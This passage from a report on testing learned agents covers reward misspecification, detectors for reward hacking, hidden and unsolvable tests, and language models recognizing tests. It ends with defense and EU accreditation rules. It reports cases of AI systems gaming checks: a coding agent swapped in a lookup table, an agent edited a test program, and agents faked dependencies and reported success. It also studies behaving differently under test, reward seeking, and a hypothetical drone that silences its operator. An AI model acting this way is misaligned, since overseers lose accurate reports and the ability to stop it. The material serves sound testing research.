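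Testers can add partial oracles, which give a verdict without a full description of correct behavior. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) describes three kinds:

- An assertion is a condition that every run must meet, such as "the drone never fires while the operator's link is down." This would reject the second mission, but it would also reject one in which enemy fire had cut the link and the drone had followed its rules.
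- A metamorphic relation links two related runs. If testers replay a mission and change only the operator's answers, the drone should treat the tower the same way both times.
- Differential testing runs two systems that should agree, such as the drone before and after retraining, and treats any disagreement as a possible fault.

The two comparisons could expose the attack even if nobody had thought of the tower, as long as they cover everything the drone destroys. But *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing policies trained by reward, notes that satisfying metamorphic relations is necessary but not sufficient for correct behavior. A drone that destroyed the tower in both missions would satisfy the relation used here.

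### More capable agents with flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied when a rising score conceals worse behavior in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed rewards in four simulators: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. Each flawed reward was a proxy for a true objective that the agent never saw. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, some replaced a goal with a similar one, and some measured a goal in only part of the environment.

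The researchers trained agents on each proxy and scored them on both measures. To vary the agents' ability, they increased the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also varied training time, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of their observations.

For five of the nine proxies, performance on the true objective fell as agents got better at optimizing the proxy. In four of those cases, the fall was abrupt because agents above a certain size switched to a different strategy. In one traffic task, for example, the true objective was short commutes and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks merged their cars from a ramp onto the highway, but larger ones stopped them on the ramp so that highway traffic never had to slow down.

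Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 20 average 25 meters per second. If it stops and the others speed up to 27, the average is 19 × 27/20, or 25.65, so the proxy rises even though the passenger in the stopped car never arrives.

Because the shifts are abrupt, testers cannot reliably predict misbehavior from trends in weaker agents. Checking whether the proxy correlated with the true objective would not have helped much either. In 30 runs of each trained agent, the two were positively correlated in most tasks, including some where the agents hacked the reward.

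A flawed reward did not always do harm. In one Riverraid task, the proxy rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so they also scored higher in the game itself. But some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game went on.

Pan and colleagues then tested whether a detector could pick out the bad agents without seeing the true objective. The detector compared each agent with a trusted one that people had already checked, measuring at regular steps in a run how differently the two would act in the same situation. The test set contained 74 agents, 38 of them problematic. The table gives the chance that a detector rated a random problematic agent as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger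 are two formulas for the distance between sets of probabilities.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Average difference (Jensen–Shannon) | Average difference (Hellinger) | Range of differences (Hellinger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
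| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60 percent on at least one task, and testers would not know in advance which detector to trust. Real cases would probably be harder, because the researchers left out agents whose behavior was ambiguous. The detectors also measure difference rather than harm, so they would flag an agent that had found a better way to do the job.

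### Detection rates and false alarms

In a larger trial three years later, Shihab, Akter and Sharma ran six automatic detectors on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments (*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, 2025). Three experts labeled 2,156 of the episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3 percent of them. Together the detectors caught 81.7 percent of the hacks, and 78.4 percent of their alarms were correct. Across the whole labeled set, those rates would mean about 375 hacks caught, 84 missed and 100 false alarms. A stricter threshold would make 85 to 90 percent of the alarms correct but catch only 65 to 70 percent of the hacks.

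At these rates, most alarms would be false if misbehavior were rare. About 6 percent of the honest episodes set off an alarm. If the drone attacked the tower in one mission out of 1,000, then 10,000 missions would include ten attacks. The detectors would catch about eight of them but also raise about 600 false alarms, so about one alarm in 75 would be real.

The two detectors that contributed most to the result compare the training reward with the true objective. A panel of five experts had to agree on that objective for each environment. The method therefore assumes that testers have already solved much of the oracle problem. If the drone's testers had a correct measure of what the operator wanted, they could score the missions with it.

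### Hidden tests for coding agents

Misbehavior takes less effort to recognize in programming tasks. Developers let an agent see some of the tests its program must pass and hide the rest. An agent that has only memorized the visible answers should fail the hidden tests.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 30 large programming tasks. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined them. In one task, OpenAI's Codex had to write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Codex first wrote a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. It later ran the test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The software that managed the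 attempts kept the table because it selected attempts by their scores on the visible tests.

A gap between results on visible and hidden tests can also arise without reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by this gap, but deliberate exploits were rare in the programs they inspected. More often, the agent had built features that worked individually but failed when combined. *Countdown-Code* (2026) argues that the gap alone is not evidence of reward hacking, and counts a program as reward hacking only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers.

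*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked hidden tests against human review. It gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard problems, along with test files the agents could read and edit. Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacks, three used shortcuts that did not solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Hidden tests also missed some bad programs. Three programs by Anthropic's Claude Code used a shortcut and passed every test.

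A language model that read the finished programs did better. GPT-5 caught ten of the twelve known hacks in 308 programs from two agents and raised three false alarms. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. But people mainly reviewed programs that some method had flagged, so the true number of hacks could be higher.

Hidden missions, which the drone never flew in training, would expose only strategies that depend on the training missions. Attacking the tower would earn points in any mission with enough refusals, so if testers scored the hidden missions by the number of sites destroyed, the drone would pass them. To catch this strategy, testers would have to measure something that the training reward left out.

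### Tasks with no honest solution

Testers can be nearly certain whether an agent cheated if they set a task that nobody can complete honestly. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) asked agents to set up software that needed a package they had no legitimate way to obtain. If the tests passed, the agent must have faked the package or changed the tests. In one system, SetupX, the agent faked the package in all 16 runs without a rule against doing so, and in 15 of 24 runs with one. SetupX has separate agents that look for setup errors, yet it reported most of the faked setups as successful.

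A mission in which the operator refuses every site would work the same way for the drone. The correct score is zero, so any points show that the drone got around a refusal, whether it attacked the tower, the operator or something nobody had thought of. In such missions, the training reward is a good oracle for this one kind of misbehavior. But the missions are unusual, and an agent might learn to recognize them.

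Testers can also detect misbehavior reliably by planting opportunities to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) leaves the solution or the hidden tests where a coding agent can find them, and records whether the agent opens them. Every recorded access is real, but the agent may cheat in other ways, so the count is a lower bound on cheating.

### What each kind of evidence costs

Outcome measures are the easiest evidence to collect, because a computer can apply them to every run, but they miss faults that leave the result unchanged. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) found that checking the final state revealed unfinished tasks but largely missed unsafe or clumsy movement. Comparing related runs exposed more of those movement failures.

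A full record of a run, called a trajectory, can reveal misconduct behind a correct result. In one *EvilGenie* run, Google's Gemini edited the testing program to remove its time limit, then submitted a program that was correct under the original tests. Only the record of file changes revealed the edit. But at ten minutes each, reading the records of 3,000 drone missions would take a person 500 hours. Language models can do a first reading, but they make mistakes. Gabor and colleagues cite a METR check in which GPT-5 wrongly flagged 4.6 percent of honest runs and missed a sixth of the hacks. At that rate, people would still have to review nearly 140 false alarms from 3,000 honest missions.

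Experts can notice things that no written rule covers, but they are expensive and sometimes disagree. Shihab and colleagues left 13,091 episodes without expert labels because of the cost. The agreement they report implies that two experts would disagree on about one episode in 20.

An agent's written reasoning can help explain why it did something. In the run above, Gemini wrote that the testing program seemed to have a fault, which makes the edit look more like a misguided repair than an attempt to cheat. This evidence is easy to collect from language models, though some now reveal less of their reasoning. A drone's flight policy produces no written reasoning, so testers would have to inspect its internal activity with a probe, a small classifier trained to recognize signs of misbehavior.

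Testers can combine these methods so that one catches what another misses, but this works less well if developers train the agent to satisfy one of them. Aether Research's *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports that training a model against a language-model monitor sometimes made a deception probe less accurate, and vice versa. A probe may therefore lose its value as an independent check even if developers never used it in training.

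### Discovery or fault

A reviewer who notices a strange tactic still has to decide whether it is bad. The dogfighting agent's head-on attack broke pilots' training rules, but it might suit an aircraft with nobody on board. In Pan and colleagues' COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions before hospitals began to fill, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. An epidemiologist might call this policy a success, but the researchers counted it as a failure because their true objective included the political cost of acting before the public could see a threat.

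The insulin task raises the same problem. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues judged the treatment by its cost, as a patient with little money might. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit per 4,200 units or so. A patient who could afford the insulin might accept the higher cost.

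Testers can use the source of a tactic's extra score to help tell a fault from a discovery. The tactic is a fault if it scores well only because it exploits a simulator error or silences or misleads the people judging the agent. It may be a discovery if it still scores well on a measure the agent cannot influence.

In a simulation, testers can build such a measure by writing down the operator's answer for every site before the mission starts, then counting only the strikes that the operator would have allowed. If the operator would have refused three of the six sites that the drone destroyed in the second mission, that mission's score drops from 60 to 30, while the first mission's score stays at 60. The measure works even if the testers never thought of the tower. It would also catch a drone that won approvals with misleading pictures, provided that whoever wrote the answers knew what was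 at each site. In live missions, testers would need a second person with independent information to supply the answers.

A drone that destroyed the tower and then attacked only permitted sites would still pass this measure. Testers therefore also need a list of things the drone must preserve whatever tactic it uses, starting with the operator's ability to stop it.

Someone with authority has to decide whose objective counts, because neither the measure nor the list can settle a dispute about what the agent is for. That decision should preferably come before the results, because afterwards it is tempting to call any high-scoring tactic a discovery. It may also differ between uses, as with the push-away turn that lifted the X-62A's crew out of their seats.

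## Agents that can tell a test from real use

Even when testers agree on what counts as misbehavior, search for it and recognize it, they learn only how the agent behaves under test. Their results apply to real use only if the agent behaves the same way there. An agent that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. This ability, called test recognition, requires neither intention nor language.

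### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

Lehman and colleagues describe, in their collection of surprises from digital evolution, an experiment by Charles Ofria with small programs that copy themselves and mutate. The programs could replicate faster by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how they evolve to withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

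Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment gave the organisms the same inputs every time. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the normal environment.

The system deleted mutants that replicated faster everywhere but kept those that replicated faster everywhere except on the test inputs, so the second kind could spread without any organism knowing what a test was. If one organism in a million had a mutation of the second kind and left 10 percent more copies per generation than the others, its descendants would make up half the population after about 145 generations. If Ofria had measured the mutants without deleting any, stopping on the test inputs would have brought no advantage.

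Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the normal environment. This removed the cue the organisms had exploited, but replication rates still rose, because the organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing a single trial. It would have had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten independent trials. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

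### How a drone could learn the same split

Training by reward can produce the same result if developers penalize misbehavior only in missions that the policy can distinguish from the rest. Suppose Hamilton's drone gains 20 points per mission for destroying the communication tower. Five percent of its training missions are tests, which all start from the same airfield. The developers deduct 1,000 points if the drone attacks the tower in a test.

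| What the drone does | Points from the attack in an ordinary mission | Points from the attack in a test mission | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always attacks the tower | 20 | −980 | −30 |
| Never attacks it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacks unless it started from the test airfield | 20 | 0 | 19 |

Training would favor the last policy, which passes every test from that airfield. If the test missions started from many airfields and had no other distinguishing feature, the drone could not learn this policy, and never attacking would score highest. The distinguishing feature could be anything the policy observes, such as a noiseless radio link or a sensor that never flickers.

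Developers can cause the same problem without training on the test missions. If they discard each version of the drone that fails the test and train another, they are selecting for drones that pass, though much more slowly than training would, because they go through few versions. A drone trained under one reward, with no penalties or selection tied to tests, would have no such incentive to behave differently in tests and in real use, though simulator errors might still cause it to.

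Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that training by reward follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that is visible in an agent's output, the equation is

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s).

Here s is how strongly an output shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which a training step changes that output's probability. The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait become more likely. Suppose 20 percent of a drone's missions show the split behavior, and a training step makes those missions 1.2 times as likely and all others 0.95 times as likely. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so the share rises to 24 percent.

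Training can reinforce a trait even when the reward does not directly depend on it. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on four-option arithmetic questions, and each prompt said that another person had suggested one of the options. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later evaluation. Following suggestions had been an easy way to earn reward, since a random guess is right only a quarter of the time. A cue that marks a test could gain the same influence if it predicts which behavior earns reward. But reward can only reinforce behavior that already occurs. In a toy simulation by the same researchers, a trait absent from all of the agent's outputs could not spread.

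### How well language models recognize tests

Unlike a drone's policy, which has to learn each cue from reward, a general language model has been trained on a great deal of text about AI and how people test it. It may therefore recognize a kind of test that it never underwent in training.

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models whether each of 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, drawn from 61 sources, came from a test or from real use. A model's score was the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps.

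Li and colleagues repeated the measurement on 12 newer models, using 413 test records and 333 real ones. They chose up to five questions for each model, because questions that worked well for one model could perform near chance on another. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

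Some of this apparent skill may come from differences in writing style. In a separate experiment, six models scored the realism of real coding sessions produced by the same six models. Differences between the models that wrote the sessions explained about 11 percent of the variation in scores, and all six judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most realistic. A study whose real sessions come mostly from one model could therefore overstate or understate how well models recognize tests.

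The judges also labeled the real sessions as tests about half the time. A model can quite reliably rate tests as more test-like than real use and still mistake much real use for a test. This error might make a model behave well in real use because it thinks someone is grading it, or act carelessly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how well models recognize tests unprompted, because a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The results also don't show whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

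### What models write about being tested

Models sometimes say, without being asked, that they suspect they are being tested. In 2024 Claude 3 Opus speculated that someone had inserted an odd sentence into its task "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Li and colleagues summarize several later findings. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in an evaluation in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model, showed the rate of such remarks rising from 20 to 80 percent during training.

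These rates are lower bounds on how often models recognize tests. Models that do not reason in writing before they answer mention tests less than 1 percent of the time, but Apollo Research found no clear sign in their behavior that these models were unaware of being tested.

Researchers have studied whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior by finding patterns in its internal activity that accompany this recognition, then strengthening or suppressing them. Li and colleagues cite two such studies from 2025 and Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and report that these interventions shifted safety-relevant behavior. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between good behavior and remarks about being tested, since easy tests might make both more common.

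Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of test runs, and in 5 percent after researchers suppress the internal pattern associated with suspecting a test. The 1 percent figure probably understates how often the model misbehaves when it does not suspect a test. But suppressing the pattern might also have damaged the model's judgment in general. Researchers can check for this by altering an unrelated pattern by the same amount and seeing whether misbehavior rises as much.

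### What training favors

Recognizing a test doesn't distort the result if the model would have behaved the same way anyway. But training may teach models to pursue whatever the grader, the process that scores their answers, rewards. Researchers call this reward seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking with the example of the boat-racing agent, which hacked its reward without any concept of a reward model. A language model that refrains from cheating only because a grader might catch it is seeking reward without hacking it.

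A reward-seeking model behaves exactly like an honest one as long as the grader rewards honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, and another copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards honesty. In both sets, the company's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

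They applied this method to checkpoints, versions of a model saved during training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. An earlier checkpoint broke the promise 40 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints also tended to side more with the grader on programming style, while their preferences between other authorities changed little.

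Højmark and colleagues put the beliefs into documents because a model might recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one transcript they chose as an illustration, GPT-5.5 still treated the conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote the code that the users preferred. The method could therefore underestimate reward seeking in models that are good at recognizing tests.

The result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this type of training, and did not find the effect. The o3 checkpoints also had no safety training, so their figures do not describe a model the public has used.

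One reason training might favor reward seeking is that it works on many different tasks. *Physics of RL*, an online post, explores this idea with a toy mathematical model. Suppose training covers 50 kinds of task in equal amounts. A skill that works on only one kind gets practice in 2 percent of attempts, while working out what the grader will check can help in all of them. In the model, reward seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough.

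The toy model assumes that reward seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post describes several of the model's other assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task directly never helps a model that thinks about the grader. A reader pointed out that arithmetic carries over well between tasks and is not reward seeking. Varied training should therefore favor honest general skills too, and the toy model does not show which it would favor more in practice.

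Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a more general framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. Such measurements would let researchers compare and test arguments about training that are now mostly qualitative. If more varied training does encourage reward seeking, as *Physics of RL* suggests, developers face a trade-off, because varying the training conditions stops an agent from relying on the quirks of one simulator but may lead a model that understands grading to rely on the grader instead.

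### Making tests harder to recognize

The most direct remedy is to remove the cues. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, did this in a simulated lunar habitat where language-model agents ran the life-support equipment. Early agents noticed that the equipment readings were zero on the first shift, that timestamps counted up from zero, that the crew had placeholder names, and that two readings in a row showed the same time. Habdank then ran the habitat for 24 simulated hours before each agent took over, used calendar dates and realistic names, and made the clock advance with every reading.

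After these and other corrections, the agents stopped describing the habitat as a simulation in their reports. The reports used words such as "simulation" in only three of 672 episodes, and never to claim that the agent was in one. But some models recorded their reasoning separately, and there, in the first six shifts, Grok 4.7 used such words in 54 of 72 episodes, GPT-6 Luna in 25 of 74 and GPT-6 Astra in 1 of 33.

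The count is crude, because an agent might use the word "simulated" while thinking about how to model the equipment. Some models returned no reasoning, so the absence of the word doesn't show that they took the habitat to be real. Even a model with recorded reasoning can recognize a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

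Developers also use language models to audit other models, and these auditors often create unrealistic situations. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate hidden behaviors in other models. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above the 13.1 of the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, although the training did not target realism separately. Testers could run the audit records through a benchmark like *EvalDetectBench* to find out whether such a gain makes audits harder to recognize as tests.

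Developers who build tests from records of real use don't have to invent a believable situation. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, deleting the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that the rest of the conversation still carries the style of the original model. Even after they replaced the last nine messages, which model had originally taken part explained between 8 and 11 percent of the variation in how test-like the conversation seemed. They recommend using conversations with models from the same family as the model under test, but a developer testing a new model before release may have few of these.

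Records are also less useful once the agent departs from them. A recording of a real flight contains real radio noise and weather, but if the drone turns where the recorded aircraft flew straight, a simulator has to generate everything that follows. The same applies when a software agent runs a command nobody ran in the original session. And records contain few of the rare situations that worry testers most, such as an operator refusing eleven strikes in one mission.

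Testers with access to a model's internals can look for signs that the model has recognized a test without saying so. Li and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which simple probes detected test recognition in the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Testers could use such a probe to set aside runs in which the model seems to suspect a test, then check whether it misbehaves more in the rest. Outside testers usually cannot do this with commercial models because they lack access to the internals. A probe may also stop working after further training because, as Soubki and colleagues point out, the model may come to represent the same trait differently.

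### How far this applies to a drone

Like the boat-racing agent, a drone's flight policy has no concept of a grader and cannot judge whether a mission seems contrived. It can behave differently in a test only if the test gives it different inputs and its training has linked those inputs to different actions, whether by reward or by accident. The findings on suspicious remarks and reward seeking therefore do not apply to it, but the Ofria experiment does.

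Engineers can investigate whether a policy could tell simulated flights from live ones by listing every input it receives, recording those inputs in both settings, and training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier succeeds, the policy could in principle learn the same distinction, and the engineers can find out which inputs reveal the simulation. If it fails, the policy is less likely to be able to tell the difference, though with more training it might still find a cue that the classifier missed. Nobody can draw up a comparable list for a language model, which may recognize a test because the story is too neat.

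Developers can also remove the incentive by keeping test missions out of training and not using results on the same test to choose among versions of the drone. This protection weakens if the drone keeps learning in the field. Suppose its developers penalized tower attacks in simulation, but nobody penalizes them in live missions. The drone could then learn to attack towers only when its radio link is noisy, and it would still pass if retested in the simulator.

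Some systems combine both kinds of agent. For example, a language model might plan missions that a narrow policy flies. A classifier that compares sensor readings would miss cues in the written orders, so the planner could recognize a test even if the flight policy could not.

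## What accreditation of a learned system would have to require

An official who has to decide whether to trust simulated tests of a learned agent faces all of these problems at once, and the US military's main manual on testing AI gives little help. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.101), which took effect on 9 December 2024, concentrates on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labeled examples. For now, it excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types. The manual would therefore cover a network that recognizes missile sites in camera images, but not a policy that learned by reward to fly to those sites and attack them, even if both ran on the same drone.

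The Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. *DoW Issuances*, its official list of manuals, shows no changes to Manual 5000.101, though it includes changes to other manuals dated as late as 10 July 2026.

The excluded agents must still pass operational tests under the department's general rules, but their testers have no procedures written for agents that learn from reward. There is a reasonable case for waiting, since untried mandatory procedures could force programs to pay for poor tests. But developers have been flying learned agents on the X-62A since 2022, so testers already need such procedures.

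### What the manual asks of other AI

The manual separates data for the AI it covers into four sets. Developers use one set to train a model, another to tune it, and a third, which they share with testers, to check the finished model. The fourth is the independent set, which developers never see. It must include examples unlike the training data and allow for false inputs, and it should grow over time. An agent trained by reward has no fixed set of examples to divide, because its actions change what it observes next. Testers would have to withhold a simulator instead.

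Testers must also describe how a system's behavior changes as it learns and record any unexpected or emergent behavior, which requires someone to notice it first. The manual mentions differential testing and fuzz testing, which feeds a system random and unexpected inputs, but leaves the choice of method to the testers.

Simulators must go through the ordinary accreditation procedure, focusing specifically on how faithfully they represent the system's performance and environment. For an agent trained by reward, testers would also have to look for simulator errors that the agent could exploit.

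Several less prominent provisions would work unchanged for agents trained by reward. Test plans must state when and how often developers train a model, including during tests. Testers must consider that training twice on the same data can produce two different models, and that compressing a model to fit another computer can change how it performs. A program office can adopt these provisions voluntarily despite the exclusion.

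### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons regardless of how engineers developed their software, so it covers agents trained by reward. It does not cover unarmed platforms. Realistic tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an adaptive enemy and stay within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must end the engagement or ask the operator for more input.

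The previous version of the directive said "ensure", and Scharre (2023) described the new wording as a softer requirement. The new wording is also more realistic, but the directive leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to further research, so a program manager cannot look up how much confidence is enough.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some defensive weapons that an operator supervises. If Hamilton's drone could attack only targets that an operator had selected, it would probably count as semi-autonomous and skip this review. If it could select targets itself and fire unless it received a refusal, it could gain by silencing its operator. That version would probably need the review, because attacking missile sites is not local defense.

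An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those approved. It is unclear whether retraining requires one, since it can change how a drone acts without changing the network design or the training program.

Officials can also waive the review, for example when the military need is urgent. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would require the department to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and explain the reason.

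On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Yearly reviews could help because methods for testing learned agents are changing quickly. But in a June letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid rewrite could put US troops and allies at risk, and asked what would limit that risk if the new version compressed testing. Anyone applying the 2023 text should check whether a new version has replaced it.

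### Guidance, and rules from outside defense

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems comes closest to what a learned agent needs. Its scope includes machine learning and does not exclude training by reward. It recommends adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail, and automated searches for outliers. It also recommends assurance cases and task-based certification.

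An assurance case is a written argument that connects a claim, such as "the drone obeys refusals", to the evidence for it and the assumptions behind it. A reviewer could, for example, ask for evidence that the simulator contains a communication tower that weapons can destroy. Task-based certification approves a system for one task at a time, so a drone might qualify for reconnaissance long before it qualifies to attack. But programs do not have to follow the guidebook. GAO noted in December 2025 that the department's test guidance, unlike its policy, is generally not binding.

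The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets binding rules on when virtual tests can count toward the approval of fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer must show what its simulation can do, how accurate and correct it is, what expertise its users need and whether it fits its purpose. The evidence includes the origin of the data, an analysis of which inputs matter most, and comparisons with physical tests. The regulation also gives an indicative safety target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the zero-failure formula, demonstrating that rate would take about 30 million hours without a death.

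Guidelines from the United Nations forum on vehicle rules contain much the same credibility assessment but are not binding. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, is binding on countries that apply it and requires manufacturers to show that their simulation results correlate with physical tests. All these rules apply to driving software however it was developed. But they treat the simulator as a measuring instrument and include no specific safeguard against software that has learned to exploit it.

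The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed the idea of learning assurance. Engineers check the data, the training process and the finished model, because they cannot check a neural network line by line as they would ordinary flight software. EASA's 2024 concept paper covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later, much as Manual 5000.101 does.

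| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Agents trained by reward |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 | Yes, though DOT&E can approve exceptions | Excluded |
| Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 | Yes, though officials can waive the senior review | Covered if they control a weapon |
| Department of Defense guidebook, 2025 | No | Covered |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes, for fully automated vehicles | Covered, without special provisions |
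| UN guidelines on automated driving | No | Covered, without special provisions |
| UN Regulation 157 | Yes, in countries that apply it | Covered, without special provisions |
| EASA concept paper, 2024 | No | Not covered |

### Seven requirements

Most of what accrediting a learned agent would require is already in one of these documents or in the existing simulation procedure, but no single rule combines it all. Seven requirements follow from past failures.

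1. *Accredit the agent version, the simulator and the use together.* DeepMind's two agents learned different habits in the same grid world from the same reward, so evidence about one policy may not apply to another. The existing procedure accredits a simulator for one use, and Manual 5000.101 requires records of model versions and simulator configurations. Neither makes the accreditation lapse when the agent changes.

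2. *Test in a simulator that developers never used for training.* Some of the navigation programs that Kadian and colleagues tested had learned to slide along simulated walls, and a second test in the same simulator would have rewarded them again. The rule on independent data in Manual 5000.101 is the nearest existing safeguard. The test inputs should also vary, because Ofria's digital organisms passed a test that always gave them the same ones.

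3. *Try to exploit the simulator before trusting it.* A comparison of typical runs would not have revealed box riding, which the hide-and-seek agents discovered only after 380 million games. Testers can train disposable agents in the simulator, reward them for high scores and study how the winners earned them. The 2025 guidebook recommends adversarial testing in general, but programs are free to ignore it.

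4. *Replay discovered strategies on real equipment.* Nobody could tell from the AlphaDogfight simulator alone whether the winning head-on attack was good flying or a product of perfect information. The US procedure and the EU regulation both require comparisons with physical tests. They let testers choose the conditions, however, and do not require them to include strategies that the agent invented.

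5. *State a bound on the failure rate, along with its assumptions.* Patriot's two losses of friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties show how easily a test of normal size can miss a fatal error. The existing procedure already requires testers to quantify the uncertainty in simulated results. For a learned agent they should also say which policy the figure describes, what mix of missions it assumes and what happens to it if the simulator lacks a trigger.

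6. *Decide in advance which changes require new tests.* After KataGo's developer retrained it to resist one attack, a slightly altered attack beat it. Manual 5000.101 requires programs to set criteria for new tests after fielding, and Directive 3000.09 requires a new review after substantial changes. A program using a learned agent would need to turn "substantial" into something it can measure.

7. *Keep watching after fielding.* Exercises had shown that Patriot identified friendly aircraft poorly, but nobody fixed the problem before the war. Directive 3000.09 calls for monitoring, and Manual 5000.101 adds automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version. Practice is less consistent. In a GAO survey of ten Pentagon AI projects, three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across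 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

### Three versions of one drone

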